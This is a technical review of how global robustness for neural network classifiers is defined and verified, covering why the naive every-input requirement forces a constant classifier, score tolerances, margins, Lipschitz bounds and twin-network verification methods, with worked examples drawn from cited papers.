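# Defining global robustness for classifiers: why the simplest definition fails and what can replace it

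## What a global robustness requirement says and the terms it uses

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to a kind of traffic sign, or a sensor reading to an activity. It is robust to the extent that small changes to an input do not change the class. Local robustness concerns small changes around one given input, while global robustness concerns every input the classifier could receive. Interest in both comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to change a correct label to a wrong one. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) mention a subtly altered stop sign that an autonomous vehicle misreads as a speed limit sign.

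Most tools for proving robustness are local. A typical evaluation, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes, solves one optimisation problem for each input in a dataset and reports the share of inputs proved robust. That share applies only to the dataset. An input that arrives after deployment is almost never in the dataset, and no certificate covers it unless it lies within the certified distance of an input that is. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) consider it highly likely that a network in use will receive inputs that no certificate covers.

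A classifier can be locally robust at every training point without being globally robust. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, fit a one-feature linear classifier to five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. The label switches at about 0.6946. If the permitted change is 0.004, all five points pass a local check, since the closest to the switch, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. But the inputs 0.693 and 0.695 are only 0.002 apart and get different labels. The local checks don't cover these inputs because both are more than 0.004 from every training point.

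Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* why testing more inputs doesn't close the gap. Input spaces usually have too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover them, and the robustness of some neighbourhoods does not imply the robustness of others. Even with a finite list of the inputs that matter, the list may be very long and each check takes noticeable time. Most local verifiers still check neighbourhoods one by one, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) raise a more practical problem in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The right size of neighbourhood is large in the middle of a class and tiny near its edge, so somebody has to choose it for each point.

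An engineer would like one statement, with one permitted distance, that covers all inputs. The simplest such statement requires every input to keep its label under every change within that distance. On ordinary input spaces, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement, which is why there are several competing definitions.

### The basic terms, on a small network

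A simple network can illustrate the definitions. Its input is a single number x between −5 and 5, and its classes are A and B. It gives class A the score x and always gives class B the score 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two scores in one of its proofs but does not limit x to this range.

A score, or logit, is the number that the network computes for a class before any conversion to probabilities. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of class i. The highest score decides the label:

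$$F(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

In the example, the label is A when x is positive and B when x is negative. At x = 0 the scores tie, and the tie-breaking rule used here assigns A.

The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. With j = F(x),

$$M(x) = f_j(x) - \max_{i \neq j} f_i(x)$$

which in the example is just |x|. Softmax confidence is the largest class probability after the softmax function has turned the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

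$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

In the example, this is $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$, which is 0.5 at $x = 0$, about 0.73 at $|x| = 1$, exactly 0.75 at $|x| = \ln 3$ (about 1.10), and 0.993 at both ends of the domain.

Margin and softmax confidence carry the same information only when there are two classes. In a ten-class network, a margin of 2 corresponds to a softmax confidence of about 0.88 if one rival is close and the other eight are far behind, but about 0.45 if all nine rivals tie. Katz and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the raw score, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use it to mean the margin, and Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use it to mean the largest softmax probability. A claim of robustness "above confidence 0.9" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which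 measure it uses. In the two-class example, a margin of 0.9 corresponds to a softmax confidence of only 0.71.

Distance needs the same care. The two common choices are the Euclidean distance L2 and the largest change in any single coordinate, L∞:

$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}, \qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i-x'_i|$$

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image by 0.1 in L∞ but by 2.8 in L2. The running example has only one coordinate, so both distances equal |x − x′|.

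The perturbation radius ε is the largest permitted distance between an input and its changed version. The example uses ε = 0.5 throughout. (Some changes that matter in practice are not small in either distance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also treat shifts, rotations and changes of brightness, and there the requirement needs a range for the shift or the brightness in place of a radius.)

Local robustness at an input x means that everything within ε of x receives the same label as x:

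$$\forall x'\!:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

The decision boundary is the set of inputs that have inputs of another predicted class arbitrarily close to them:

$$\{x : \forall r>0\ \exists x'\ \text{with}\ \|x-x'\| \le r\ \text{and}\ F(x') \neq F(x)\}$$

In the example, the boundary is the single point 0. Local robustness at ε = 0.5 holds for x ≥ 0.5 and for x < −0.5, and fails in between. Every point in a test set of −4, −1, 2 and 3 would pass.

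The last basic term is the Lipschitz constant, a bound K on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. For the score of class i, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, write it as $K_i$:

$$|f_i(x)-f_i(x')| \le K_i\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

In the example, K is 1 for A's score and 0 for B's, so changing the input by 0.5 changes neither score by more than 0.5. K depends on the distance used, so a constant for L2 can't be used directly in a requirement stated in L∞.

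### Why a counterexample is a pair

The example network gives x = 2 the label A. With that label as a fixed reference, a single run that returns B for an input between 1.5 and 2.5 would prove that the network is not locally robust at x = 2. Computer scientists use the term "safety property" for a property that one bad run can refute.

Now suppose the claim is global. A run on 0.3 gives A, and there is nothing wrong with that. A run on −0.1 gives B, and there is nothing wrong with that either. Only together do they refute anything, because the two inputs are 0.4 apart, within ε, and their labels differ. In symbols the change from local to global is one extra quantifier:

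$$\forall x, x'\!:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

A 2-safety property is a property whose violations always show up in two runs. Such properties belong to the larger family of hyperproperties, which relate several runs of the same system; Boetius and Leue take that term from a 2008 paper by Clarkson and Schneider. Other global requirements also compare two runs. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output may change based on the distance between the two inputs. Athavale and colleagues also treat fairness as a comparison of two runs, requiring that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender, but are otherwise close, get the same decision.

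The extra quantifier makes verification harder. The usual way to verify a 2-safety property is self-composition, in which the verifier works on two copies of the network, one with input x and one with input x′, and constrains the inputs to lie within ε of each other. This doubles the size of the problem. Katz and colleagues identify a further difficulty with ReLU neurons, the common type that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Near one fixed input, a verifier can often establish that a neuron's input stays on one side of zero, which leaves one case to examine instead of two. Over a whole domain, it can do this for fewer neurons. In 2017 their tool could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues reported results for a confidence-based form of global robustness on networks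 500 ReLU neurons wide, where the best earlier tool had reached 15 neurons. Even so, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still describe the verification of such properties as much less explored than the local kind.

When a global robustness requirement is stated over pairs of inputs, an alleged violation must consist of two inputs. Anyone with access to the network can check it by measuring the distance between the inputs, running the network on each, and comparing the outputs. This check is worth doing because many verifiers overestimate the set of outputs a network can produce, and Fukuda and colleagues note that such a verifier may return a pair that does not violate the property.

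### Robust does not mean correct

These formulas do not refer to the true class, so a classifier can be robust and still be wrong. Suppose that in the example the true dividing line between A and B is at 1. The network outputs A for every input from 0.3 to 1.3, so it is locally robust at x = 0.8, even though the correct class there is B. Similarly, a classifier that outputs A everywhere has no counterexample pair, regardless of the true classes.

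Papers differ on whether robustness depends on the correct label. Katz and colleagues describe their aim as proving that small changes to a correctly classified input cannot cause a misclassification, but their formal definitions compare the network's outputs only with each other. Mu and Lim tabulate the measures in use and find both kinds. "Adversarial accuracy" counts an input only if the network classified the unchanged version correctly, whereas the failure rate of adversarial attacks has no such condition. They also ask which input is the adversarial example when the original gets the wrong label and a close neighbour gets the right one. The pair property doesn't depend on the answer, because two close inputs that get different labels violate it whichever label is right.

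Some measures combine correctness and robustness. Leino and colleagues report verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is both correct and provably robust, and they reach 63% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58. This measure needs true labels, which nobody has for all possible inputs, so it can only describe a labelled dataset. A global requirement therefore compares the classifier's answers with each other. Most specifications should also cover correctness, which needs a separate accuracy requirement.

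### Letters that change meaning

Authors in this field use the same few Greek letters in conflicting roles.

| Work | Distance between inputs | Another letter, and its meaning there |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | δ | ε: permitted change in a score |
| Boetius and Leue | δ | ε: permitted change in a score |
| Fukuda and colleagues | ε | δ: permitted change in a score |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | ε | δ: threshold on the margin |
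| Athavale and colleagues (2024) | ε | κ: threshold on softmax confidence |
| Athavale and colleagues (2026) | ε | τ: threshold on softmax confidence |
| Izza and Marques-Silva | ε | κ: the classifier itself |
| Mu and Lim | ε | κ: tolerated share of misclassified neighbours |

The first and third rows are the easiest to confuse. Katz and colleagues write "(δ, ε)-globally-robust" and Fukuda and colleagues write "(ε, δ)-globally robust", and both put the input distance first. So "(0.1, 0.5)" means much the same in both papers, but "ε = 0.5" is a score change in Katz and colleagues' notation and an input distance in Fukuda and colleagues'. A requirement that takes a number from a paper should also state what the number bounds.

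From here on, ε is the permitted distance between inputs, t is the permitted change in a score, m is a threshold on the margin, and κ is a threshold on softmax confidence. K is a Lipschitz constant, and ⊥ is an extra output that a classifier can give instead of naming a class.

### The order of work

Writing a global robustness requirement, or judging a claim to meet one, works best in a fixed order. The first step is to take the naive requirement, that every input keeps its label, and look for a pair of inputs that violates it. If there is one, the next step is to choose how to weaken the requirement: let scores move by a bounded amount, exempt inputs with low confidence, let the classifier abstain, restrict the requirement to a region, or accept a stated probability of failure. The last step is to set ε and the distance it is measured in, along with whichever of t, m, κ or a probability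 the chosen repair needs.

The next step is to check how many inputs the requirement still covers. In the running example, softmax confidence never rises above 0.9934, so a requirement that applies only above κ = 0.995 would cover no input in the domain and would therefore hold for this network at any ε.

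## Why requiring every input to keep its label cannot work

The domain D is the set of all inputs the classifier could receive. The naive global requirement is that any two inputs in D within a fixed distance ε > 0 of each other have the same label. This only rules out label changes caused by small changes to the input, but small changes add up. If one small change can't alter the label, then a thousand in a row can't either, and a thousand may be enough to turn any input into any other.

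### The proof

Suppose D is convex, which means that the straight line between any two inputs in D stays inside D. The interval from −5 to 5 is convex, and so is the set of all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Take any two inputs a and b in D, and cut the line between them into N equal steps, where N is the distance divided by ε, rounded up:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\|a-b\|}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil, \qquad p_k = a + \frac{k}{N}(b-a), \quad k = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

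Every point $p_k$ lies in D because D is convex. Neighbouring points are ‖a − b‖/N apart, which is at most ε, so the requirement applies to each neighbouring pair:

$$F(a) = F(p_0) = F(p_1) = \dots = F(p_N) = F(b)$$

So a and b have the same label. This holds for any a and b, so F gives every input in D the same label. Conversely, a constant classifier meets the requirement at any ε, so on a convex domain the naive requirement is equivalent to requiring a constant classifier.

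The proof uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it also applies to decision trees and hand-written rules. Even a classifier that outputs A for every input except one fails.

In the running example, the domain runs from −5 to 5 and ε is 0.5, so the chain from one end to the other has 20 steps. The classifier assigns label B to the points in the chain from −5 to −0.5 and label A to those from 0 to 5, so the step from −0.5 to 0 violates the requirement.

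A chain between any two images needs few steps. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞, however many pixels they have. At a radius of 8/255, 32 steps are therefore always enough (255/8 = 31.875, rounded up). In L2, an all-black and an all-white MNIST image are 28 apart, so 18 steps are enough at the radius of 1.58 that Leino and colleagues use on MNIST.

The proof also gives a quick way to find a violation. If two inputs have different labels, their midpoint's label must differ from that of at least one of them. Running the classifier on the midpoint therefore gives a differently labelled pair half as far apart, and this step can be repeated. In the running example, the tests are at 0, −2.5, −1.25, −0.625 and −0.3125. The last test leaves −0.3125 and 0, which have different labels and are less than 0.5 apart. Five halvings are also enough for any two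 differently labelled images at an L∞ radius of 8/255, because 1/32 is slightly less than 8/255. So if a classifier on a convex domain has ever produced two different labels, five more runs can show that it violates the naive requirement at that radius.

The naive requirement covers every input, including the cross-fades between two photographs, so violations there count even though no camera would produce such images. The problem probably isn't limited to cross-fades, since *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports boundaries close to natural inputs across several architectures and datasets.

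### Using a smaller or a variable radius

Making ε smaller lengthens the chain but still leaves a violating pair. At ε = 0.001, the chain in the running example has 10,000 steps, and finding a violating pair takes 14 halvings. A smaller ε does reduce the share of inputs that have a differently labelled neighbour, which matters for probabilistic requirements, but the naive requirement allows no violations. No value of ε makes it useful, because only constant classifiers meet it when ε is above 0, and every classifier meets it at ε = 0, where it compares each input only with itself.

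Letting the radius depend on the input is more promising. The radius could be large in the middle of a class and tiny near its edge, which is how Katz and colleagues say it should vary in local checks. Each input x would then need some radius r(x) > 0 within which every input has the same label as x.

The chain proof no longer works as it stands, because the steps can shrink without limit. If r(x) = |x|/2 in the running example, the largest permitted steps from 5 toward 0 lead to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625, and never reach 0.

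A different argument shows that the label still can't change. Suppose every input has a positive radius, and let p be the furthest point along the line from a to b such that every point before it has a's label. Since p has a positive radius, all inputs close enough to p share its label. Some of those lie just before p and have a's label (or p is a itself), so p has a's label too. If p came before b, the points just after p would also have a's label, so p would not be the furthest such point. So p is b, and b has the same label as a.

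A function is locally constant if every point has a neighbourhood on which the function doesn't change. Any locally constant function on a connected domain is constant, where "connected" means roughly that the domain is in one piece. Every convex domain is connected, and so are some non-convex ones, such as an L-shaped domain.

In the running example, r(x) = |x|/2 works for every input except 0. No positive radius works at 0, because every such radius includes negative inputs, which have the label B. In general, no positive radius works for an input exactly when the input lies on the decision boundary.

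Every classifier meets a requirement that exempts only the boundary and demands a positive radius everywhere else, because an input off the boundary has such a radius by definition. A useful requirement has to set a minimum radius, and then it also has to exempt inputs closer to the boundary than that minimum.

### Whole-number pixel values

Stored images usually have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so the actual domain is a grid of separate points. Most points on the line between two images are not valid inputs, so the proof above doesn't apply directly.

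The argument needs only a small change when pixel values must be whole numbers. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, each step can move every pixel up to 8 levels towards its target value. Two pixel values differ by at most 255 levels, so a chain of at most 32 steps still connects any two images, and every image in the chain has whole-number pixel values. At a radius of one level, 1/255, the chain needs at most 255 steps.

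If ε is smaller than one level, no image has another image within ε, because two distinct images differ by at least one level in some pixel. The requirement then compares each image only with itself, so every classifier meets it, even one that gives each image a fixed random label. A proof of the naive requirement at an L∞ radius of 0.003 on 8-bit images would be worthless, because one level is about 0.0039.

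The grid also shows that the chain argument is more general than an argument from decision boundaries. No image on the grid has other images arbitrarily close to it, so by definition no image lies on the decision boundary. But the naive requirement still forces the classifier to be constant when the radius is one level or more.

### When the naive requirement can hold

The proof requires only a chain of permitted changes between inputs of different classes. Two inputs are linked if a permitted change turns one into the other, and they are in the same group if a chain of links connects them. A classifier then meets the naive requirement if and only if it gives all inputs within each group the same label.

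If the requirement holds, any two linked inputs have the same label, so every input in a group does too. Conversely, if each group has one label, any two linked inputs have the same label because they are in the same group. A classifier that meets the requirement can therefore use at most as many labels as there are groups. On a convex domain with a fixed radius, there is only one group.

Gaps in the domain can create several groups. Suppose the running example can never receive an input between −0.3 and 0.3, so its domain consists of [−5, −0.3] and [0.3, 5]. The closest inputs with different labels are then 0.6 apart, so the naive requirement holds at ε = 0.5 even though the classifier uses both labels. If the gap ran only from −0.2 to 0.2, the inputs −0.2 and 0.2 would violate the requirement. A gap of exactly 0.5 would also be too narrow, because the requirement includes pairs at distance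 exactly ε. The label must also switch inside the gap. A network that switched at x = 1 would fail with any of these gaps, because 0.9 and 1.1 would both be in the domain and get different labels.

If the radius can vary with the input, a gap of any width is enough. For example, if only the point 0 is removed from the domain, r(x) = |x|/2 works for every remaining input. The fixed radius of 0.5 still fails, because −0.1 and 0.1 are within 0.5 of each other but have different labels.

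These gaps suffice when the changed input also belongs to the domain, but an attacker or a faulty sensor may produce inputs that don't. If x must lie in the domain but x′ can be anywhere, the gap has to be more than twice as wide as ε. Leino and colleagues prove that two locally robust points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. In the running example, the domain with the gap from −0.3 to 0.3 fails this stricter version, because changing 0.3 by 0.5 can give −0.2, which gets the label B. A gap from −0.6 to 0.6 satisfies it. Real data may have such gaps between classes, but a requirement that relies on them has to specify the region that the data occupy.

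Categorical features create gaps without any such assumption about the data. Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Inputs in different categories therefore never count as close, and their labels may differ. Within one category, though, the numerical features usually form a convex set, so the chain proof still applies. For example, if a bank's credit model uses income, age and whether the applicant owns a home, the naive requirement would let it give homeowners and renters different answers, but income and age could not affect the answer within either group. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider the approach too limited for robustness, where a change in numerical inputs alone must normally be able to change the class.

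### How the literature states the failure

Papers on global robustness usually state this failure in a sentence or two before introducing their own definition. Boetius and Leue come closest to stating the theorem when they write that requiring the same output throughout every ball forces the network to produce the same output for all inputs. Their claim is correct as stated because their domain, a bounded hyperrectangle (a box with one dimension for each input feature), is convex.

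Leino and colleagues write that local robustness can't hold at every point unless the model is "entirely degenerate", because some points will always be arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. The claim is correct for their networks because they accept every vector of real numbers, so the domain is again convex.

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the naive definition "makes sense only for selected distance metrics", meaning ones that don't compare inputs close to the boundary. They added that without an exemption for such inputs, only degenerate networks that map every input to a single label can be safe. Their remark about distance fits the exact condition well, because the choice of distance determines which inputs are linked.

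In 2026 Athavale and colleagues called the naive definition "unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier", because inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. This claim is slightly too broad, because they allow the input space to be any set of real vectors, including one with gaps. It is correct for the box-shaped input spaces on which they run their verifier.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen make the broadest claim, that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the naive requirement for any non-trivial perturbation. They call a classifier non-trivial if it has at least two classes and assigns each of them to some input. They don't define a non-trivial perturbation, and whether the claim is true depends on that definition. Their images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so the domain has no gaps. But they consider many kinds of change besides a small change to every pixel, and some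 of these can't turn every image into every other, even when applied repeatedly.

The following table applies the exact condition to four of these kinds of change, for 28 × 28 images.

| Permitted change | Images that chains connect | Classifiers that meet the naive requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by up to 8/255 | Any two, in at most 32 steps | Only constant ones |
| Brighten all pixels equally, by up to 0.1 | Any two, in at most 20 steps | Only constant ones |
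| Shift the image by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | Any two, in at most 20 steps | Only constant ones |
| Blacken one fixed square | Those that agree outside the square | All that ignore the square |

Repeated brightening or shifting, as in the second and third rows, eventually makes all images identical, even though brightening a picture of a 3 never turns it into a picture of a 7. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so after ten increases of 0.1 every image is completely white. All images must therefore have the same label as the white one. When shifting an image, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen fill the vacated pixels with black, so after ten shifts of three pixels every image is completely black.

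Blackening a fixed square is different because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the chain ends after one step. Two images belong to the same group only if they agree everywhere outside the square. A classifier that ignores the pixels inside the square meets the naive requirement for this change, and it can still tell all ten digits apart using the rest of the image. So the claim is false if blackening a square counts as a non-trivial perturbation. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen allow for this elsewhere in the paper, treating a perturbation that never changes the label as a special case of their optimisation problem.

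Their measurements suggest that real networks can come close to this case. They compute the margin above which a given change can no longer alter a network's label, and report it as an average percentage of the largest margin the network can reach. If the naive requirement held, this figure would be close to zero. For a 5 × 5 black square in the top-left corner of an MNIST image, it is between 0.6% and 2% for a small fully connected network and about 2% for a convolutional one. For a square of the same size near the centre, where the digit is, it is 60% for the fully connected network and 18 to 19% for the convolutional one. For shifts of one to three pixels in both directions, it is 93% and 99% on two convolutional networks.

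The corner pixels have some effect on both networks, so the naive requirement still fails for both. A designer could make it hold exactly for the corner square by disconnecting those 25 pixels from the network. That would probably reduce accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where the corners are almost always blank, but it would not protect against changes anywhere else in the image.

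## Allowing scores to move by a bounded amount

A label can't change gradually, but a score can. The oldest repair therefore compares the scores of two nearby inputs instead of their labels, and lets them differ a little. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, contains an early version of this definition. Katz and colleagues, from the same group, stated it more fully later that year. With t as the score tolerance, the requirement is:

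$$\forall x, x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |f_i(x)-f_i(x')| \le t \ \text{ for every class } i$$

The same ε and t apply to the whole domain, so nobody has to choose a radius for each input. Katz and colleagues also argue that the definition works better for inputs on a decision boundary, because it only requires the network to give close inputs similar scores.

In the running example, the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 get different labels, which violates the naive requirement. But A's score rises only from −0.1 to 0.1 and B's stays at 0, so neither score changes by more than 0.2. The smallest tolerance this network meets at ε = 0.5 is t = 0.5, because moving the input by 0.5 moves A's score by 0.5.

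The chain argument still works, but its conclusion is weaker. If each step can change a score by up to t, then N steps can change it by up to Nt. The 20 steps across the running example's domain allow A's score to change by up to 10, which is exactly how much it changes between −5 and 5. For images at an L∞ radius of 8/255, no score can vary by more than 32t over the whole domain, but the classifier can still assign any number of labels.

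A Lipschitz bound implies a score tolerance. If K is the largest of the constants $K_i$, then inputs within ε of each other have scores within Kε, so the network meets t = Kε. The converse doesn't hold, as a score that jumps by 0.4 at one point and is flat everywhere else shows. It meets t = 0.5 at any ε but has no Lipschitz constant, because the jump happens over an arbitrarily short distance. Boetius and Leue treat the two as separate specifications, because a score tolerance sets the same limit for every pair of inputs within ε, however close they are.

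### What the tolerance implies about labels

Suppose x has label j, and x′ is within ε of x. At worst, the score of class j falls by t and the score of some rival class i rises by t:

$$f_j(x') - f_i(x') \ \ge\ \big(f_j(x)-t\big) - \big(f_i(x)+t\big) \ \ge\ M(x) - 2t$$

The margin can therefore shrink by at most 2t. If M(x) is greater than 2t, class j still has the highest score at x′, so the label doesn't change. If M(x) is 2t or less, the tolerance alone doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

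Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) use a version of this rule in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*. Each neuron in their networks outputs the L∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, plus a constant. Changing the input by some L∞ distance changes the neuron's output by at most that distance, and the same holds for any network made only of these neurons. These networks therefore have K = 1 and meet t = ε over the whole domain, without any verifier. An input's label can't change at any distance below half its margin, and one run of the network gives that margin. The paper's main results come from a hybrid that adds a small conventional two-layer network on top of a distance network. Zhang and colleagues certify the hybrid as correct and robust on 93.09% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, and on 35.42% of images from CIFAR-10,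 a set of small colour photographs, at 8/255. The half-margin rule doesn't carry over directly to the hybrid, because conventional neurons can enlarge a change.

In the running example, t is 0.5, so the rule guarantees the label only for margins above 1. The true limit is 0.5, because an input of 0.6 or −0.6 can't cross 0 with a change of 0.5. The rule's limit is twice as high as necessary because it allows for both scores to move by t in opposite directions, and here B's score never moves. The rule covers 80% of the domain by length, but 90% is locally robust.

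Giving each class its own tolerance removes the slack in this example. If class i's score can change by at most $t_i$, then class i can't overtake class j when their scores are more than $t_i + t_j$ apart. Here the sum is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which is the true limit.

The slack also depends on how the network represents its scores. If the network gives A the score x/2 and B the score −x/2, every label, margin and softmax confidence stays the same, but t falls to 0.25 and the 2t rule gives the true limit of 0.5. Adding 100x to both original scores, which makes them 101x and 100x, also preserves the labels, margins and confidences, but t rises to 50.5. The rule then requires a margin above 101, although the network's largest margin is 5.

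Adding the same amount to every score never affects the classifier's decisions, so a requirement about labels shouldn't depend on it. We can instead limit the change in the difference between two scores, $f_j - f_i$, because anything added to both cancels out. The label then cannot change if the margin exceeds that limit, so the factor of two is no longer needed. In the example, the limit is 0.5 for all three versions of the network.

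### Why a small tolerance can be meaningless

Multiplying both scores in the running example by 0.001 changes them to 0.001x and 0, so the network meets t = 0.0005 at ε = 0.5. Every input keeps its label, even though this bound looks a thousand times better than the original 0.5. The decision boundary is still at 0, and the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 still get different labels.

The same trick works on any classifier whose scores stay within a finite range, even one that gives each image a fixed random label. Multiplying all the scores by a small enough positive number makes the classifier meet any tolerance above zero. A requirement that specifies only ε and t therefore places no restriction on the labels. On an ordinary network, somebody could scale the scores after training by multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 0.001.

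Stating the tolerance in softmax probabilities doesn't prevent this. After the scaling, the probability of class A varies from about 0.4988 at x = −5 to 0.5012 at x = 5, so the network would satisfy a requirement that no probability change by more than 0.01, even between inputs at opposite ends of the domain.

A Lipschitz limit has the same weakness, because it restricts how steeply the score changes but not where the label changes. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that if two classes occupy closed sets (sets that contain their own edges), the sign of some score function with K = 1 separates them perfectly. One such function is the distance to a boundary between the classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. The boundary can be extremely jagged, and the paper reports experiments in which networks with K = 1 learned an almost fractal one.

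Scaling does not change the ratio of the margin to t. In the scaled network, the 2t rule requires a margin above 0.001, and the inputs with such a margin are again those below −1 or above 1. A claim about a classifier should therefore report t together with the share of relevant inputs whose margin exceeds 2t, because even a very small t is not reassuring without information about margins.

### When limiting the change in output is the right goal

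Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that limiting the change in the outputs "cannot capture the desired robustness property for classifiers", namely that the label stays the same. The scaling example supports their objection, but the definition remains in use. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists it beside a definition based on abstention and concludes that the field still lacks a precise definition of global robustness.

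The objection can be met by adding a margin condition. For the running example, the requirement could be that no score changes by more than 0.5 between inputs within 0.5 of each other, and that the label must stay the same whenever the first input's margin exceeds 1. The second part then follows from the first. (A margin threshold can also serve as the whole requirement, with no limit on individual scores.)

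The objection also doesn't apply to regression networks, which output a number, such as a price or a distance, instead of a class. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) points out that regression has no equivalent of keeping the same label. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) defines robustness as an unchanged class for classifiers and a limited change in value for regression models. The scaling trick also fails for regression, because multiplying a distance estimate by 0.001 makes it wrong.

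A useful value of t can come from a safety requirement, as in the cruise control case study in Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*. They simulate a car that follows another car. A network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to set the acceleration. They calculate that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. The network's error on unaltered images is up to 0.0730, which leaves 0.0670 for the effect of altered pixels. They prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 can change the estimate by at most 0.0568, so the total error is at most 0.1298.

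In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with attacks of that size, the error never exceeded 0.14. With pixel changes of 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14 but the car stayed safe. With changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. The proof's weak point is its assumption that the network's error on images outside the dataset is also at most 0.0730, the worst error within it.

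### Proving a tolerance with two linked copies

Katz and colleagues prove a tolerance t by self-composition, in which a solver searches two copies of the network for a pair of inputs within ε of each other on which some score differs by t or more. If no such pair exists, the network meets the tolerance. Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with n of them may require $2^n$ cases, and two copies may require $2^{2n}$. Boetius and Leue show how to check the same property with general-purpose verifiers. They add a small network in front that produces pairs of close inputs and another behind that computes t minus the largest score change. The verifier then only has to show that the result is never negative.

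Because the global check was too slow in 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested checking the score tolerance around individual inputs in the meantime. They tested five inputs to a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a radius of 0.018 around each. Three inputs met a tolerance of 0.01, four met 0.02 and all five met 0.03, but the slowest proof took more than ten hours on one machine.

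Wang and colleagues made the global check much faster by also linking the copies inside the network. For every hidden neuron, they add a variable for the difference between its values in the two copies. They illustrate the benefit on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 0.5x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.5x_1 + x_2), \quad y = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2)$$

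At an L∞ radius of 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Suppose a verifier saves time by computing the range of each layer before moving to the next. If it treats the two copies of the network separately, it finds only that each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1.5 in both copies. This loses the information that the two copies are close, so the best limit it can prove for the output change is 1.5.

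With the difference variables, the verifier finds that the input to each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. This bound is still above 0.2, for much the same reason that the 2t rule is often too cautious. The calculation allows h₁ to rise by 0.15 while h₂ falls by 0.15, but raising h₁ by 0.15 means raising both inputs by 0.1, which can't lower h₂.

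On networks that predict fuel consumption, Wang and colleagues' method took 50 seconds at 64 hidden neurons, while neither of the two exact methods they tried finished within 24 hours. On the smaller networks, where they could compute the exact answer, their limits were about 13% to 40% too high. On MNIST, they proved limits for a network with 5,824 hidden neurons in 3.5 hours, at a radius of 2/255. For two of the network's ten scores, these limits were 1.521 and 1.175, and an attack on images from the dataset changed the scores by at most 0.519 and 0.407. The true maximum change for each score lies between the attack's result and the proven limit.

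The rule for separate tolerances implies that neither of those two digits can overtake the other if their scores differ by more than 2.696. Wang and colleagues don't report how many images have a gap that large, so their result doesn't show how many labels are safe.

### Branch and bound in 2026

When a verifier proves a limit that is too high to establish the required t, the verifier can split the problem into cases and prove a tighter limit for each, a method called branch and bound. Verifiers normally split on whether the input to one neuron is positive or negative. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, instead splits on whether that input is larger in the first copy of the network or in the second. SABRE first runs an earlier verifier, RaVeN, which uses Wang and colleagues' way of bounding ReLU differences, and splits only if RaVeN fails.

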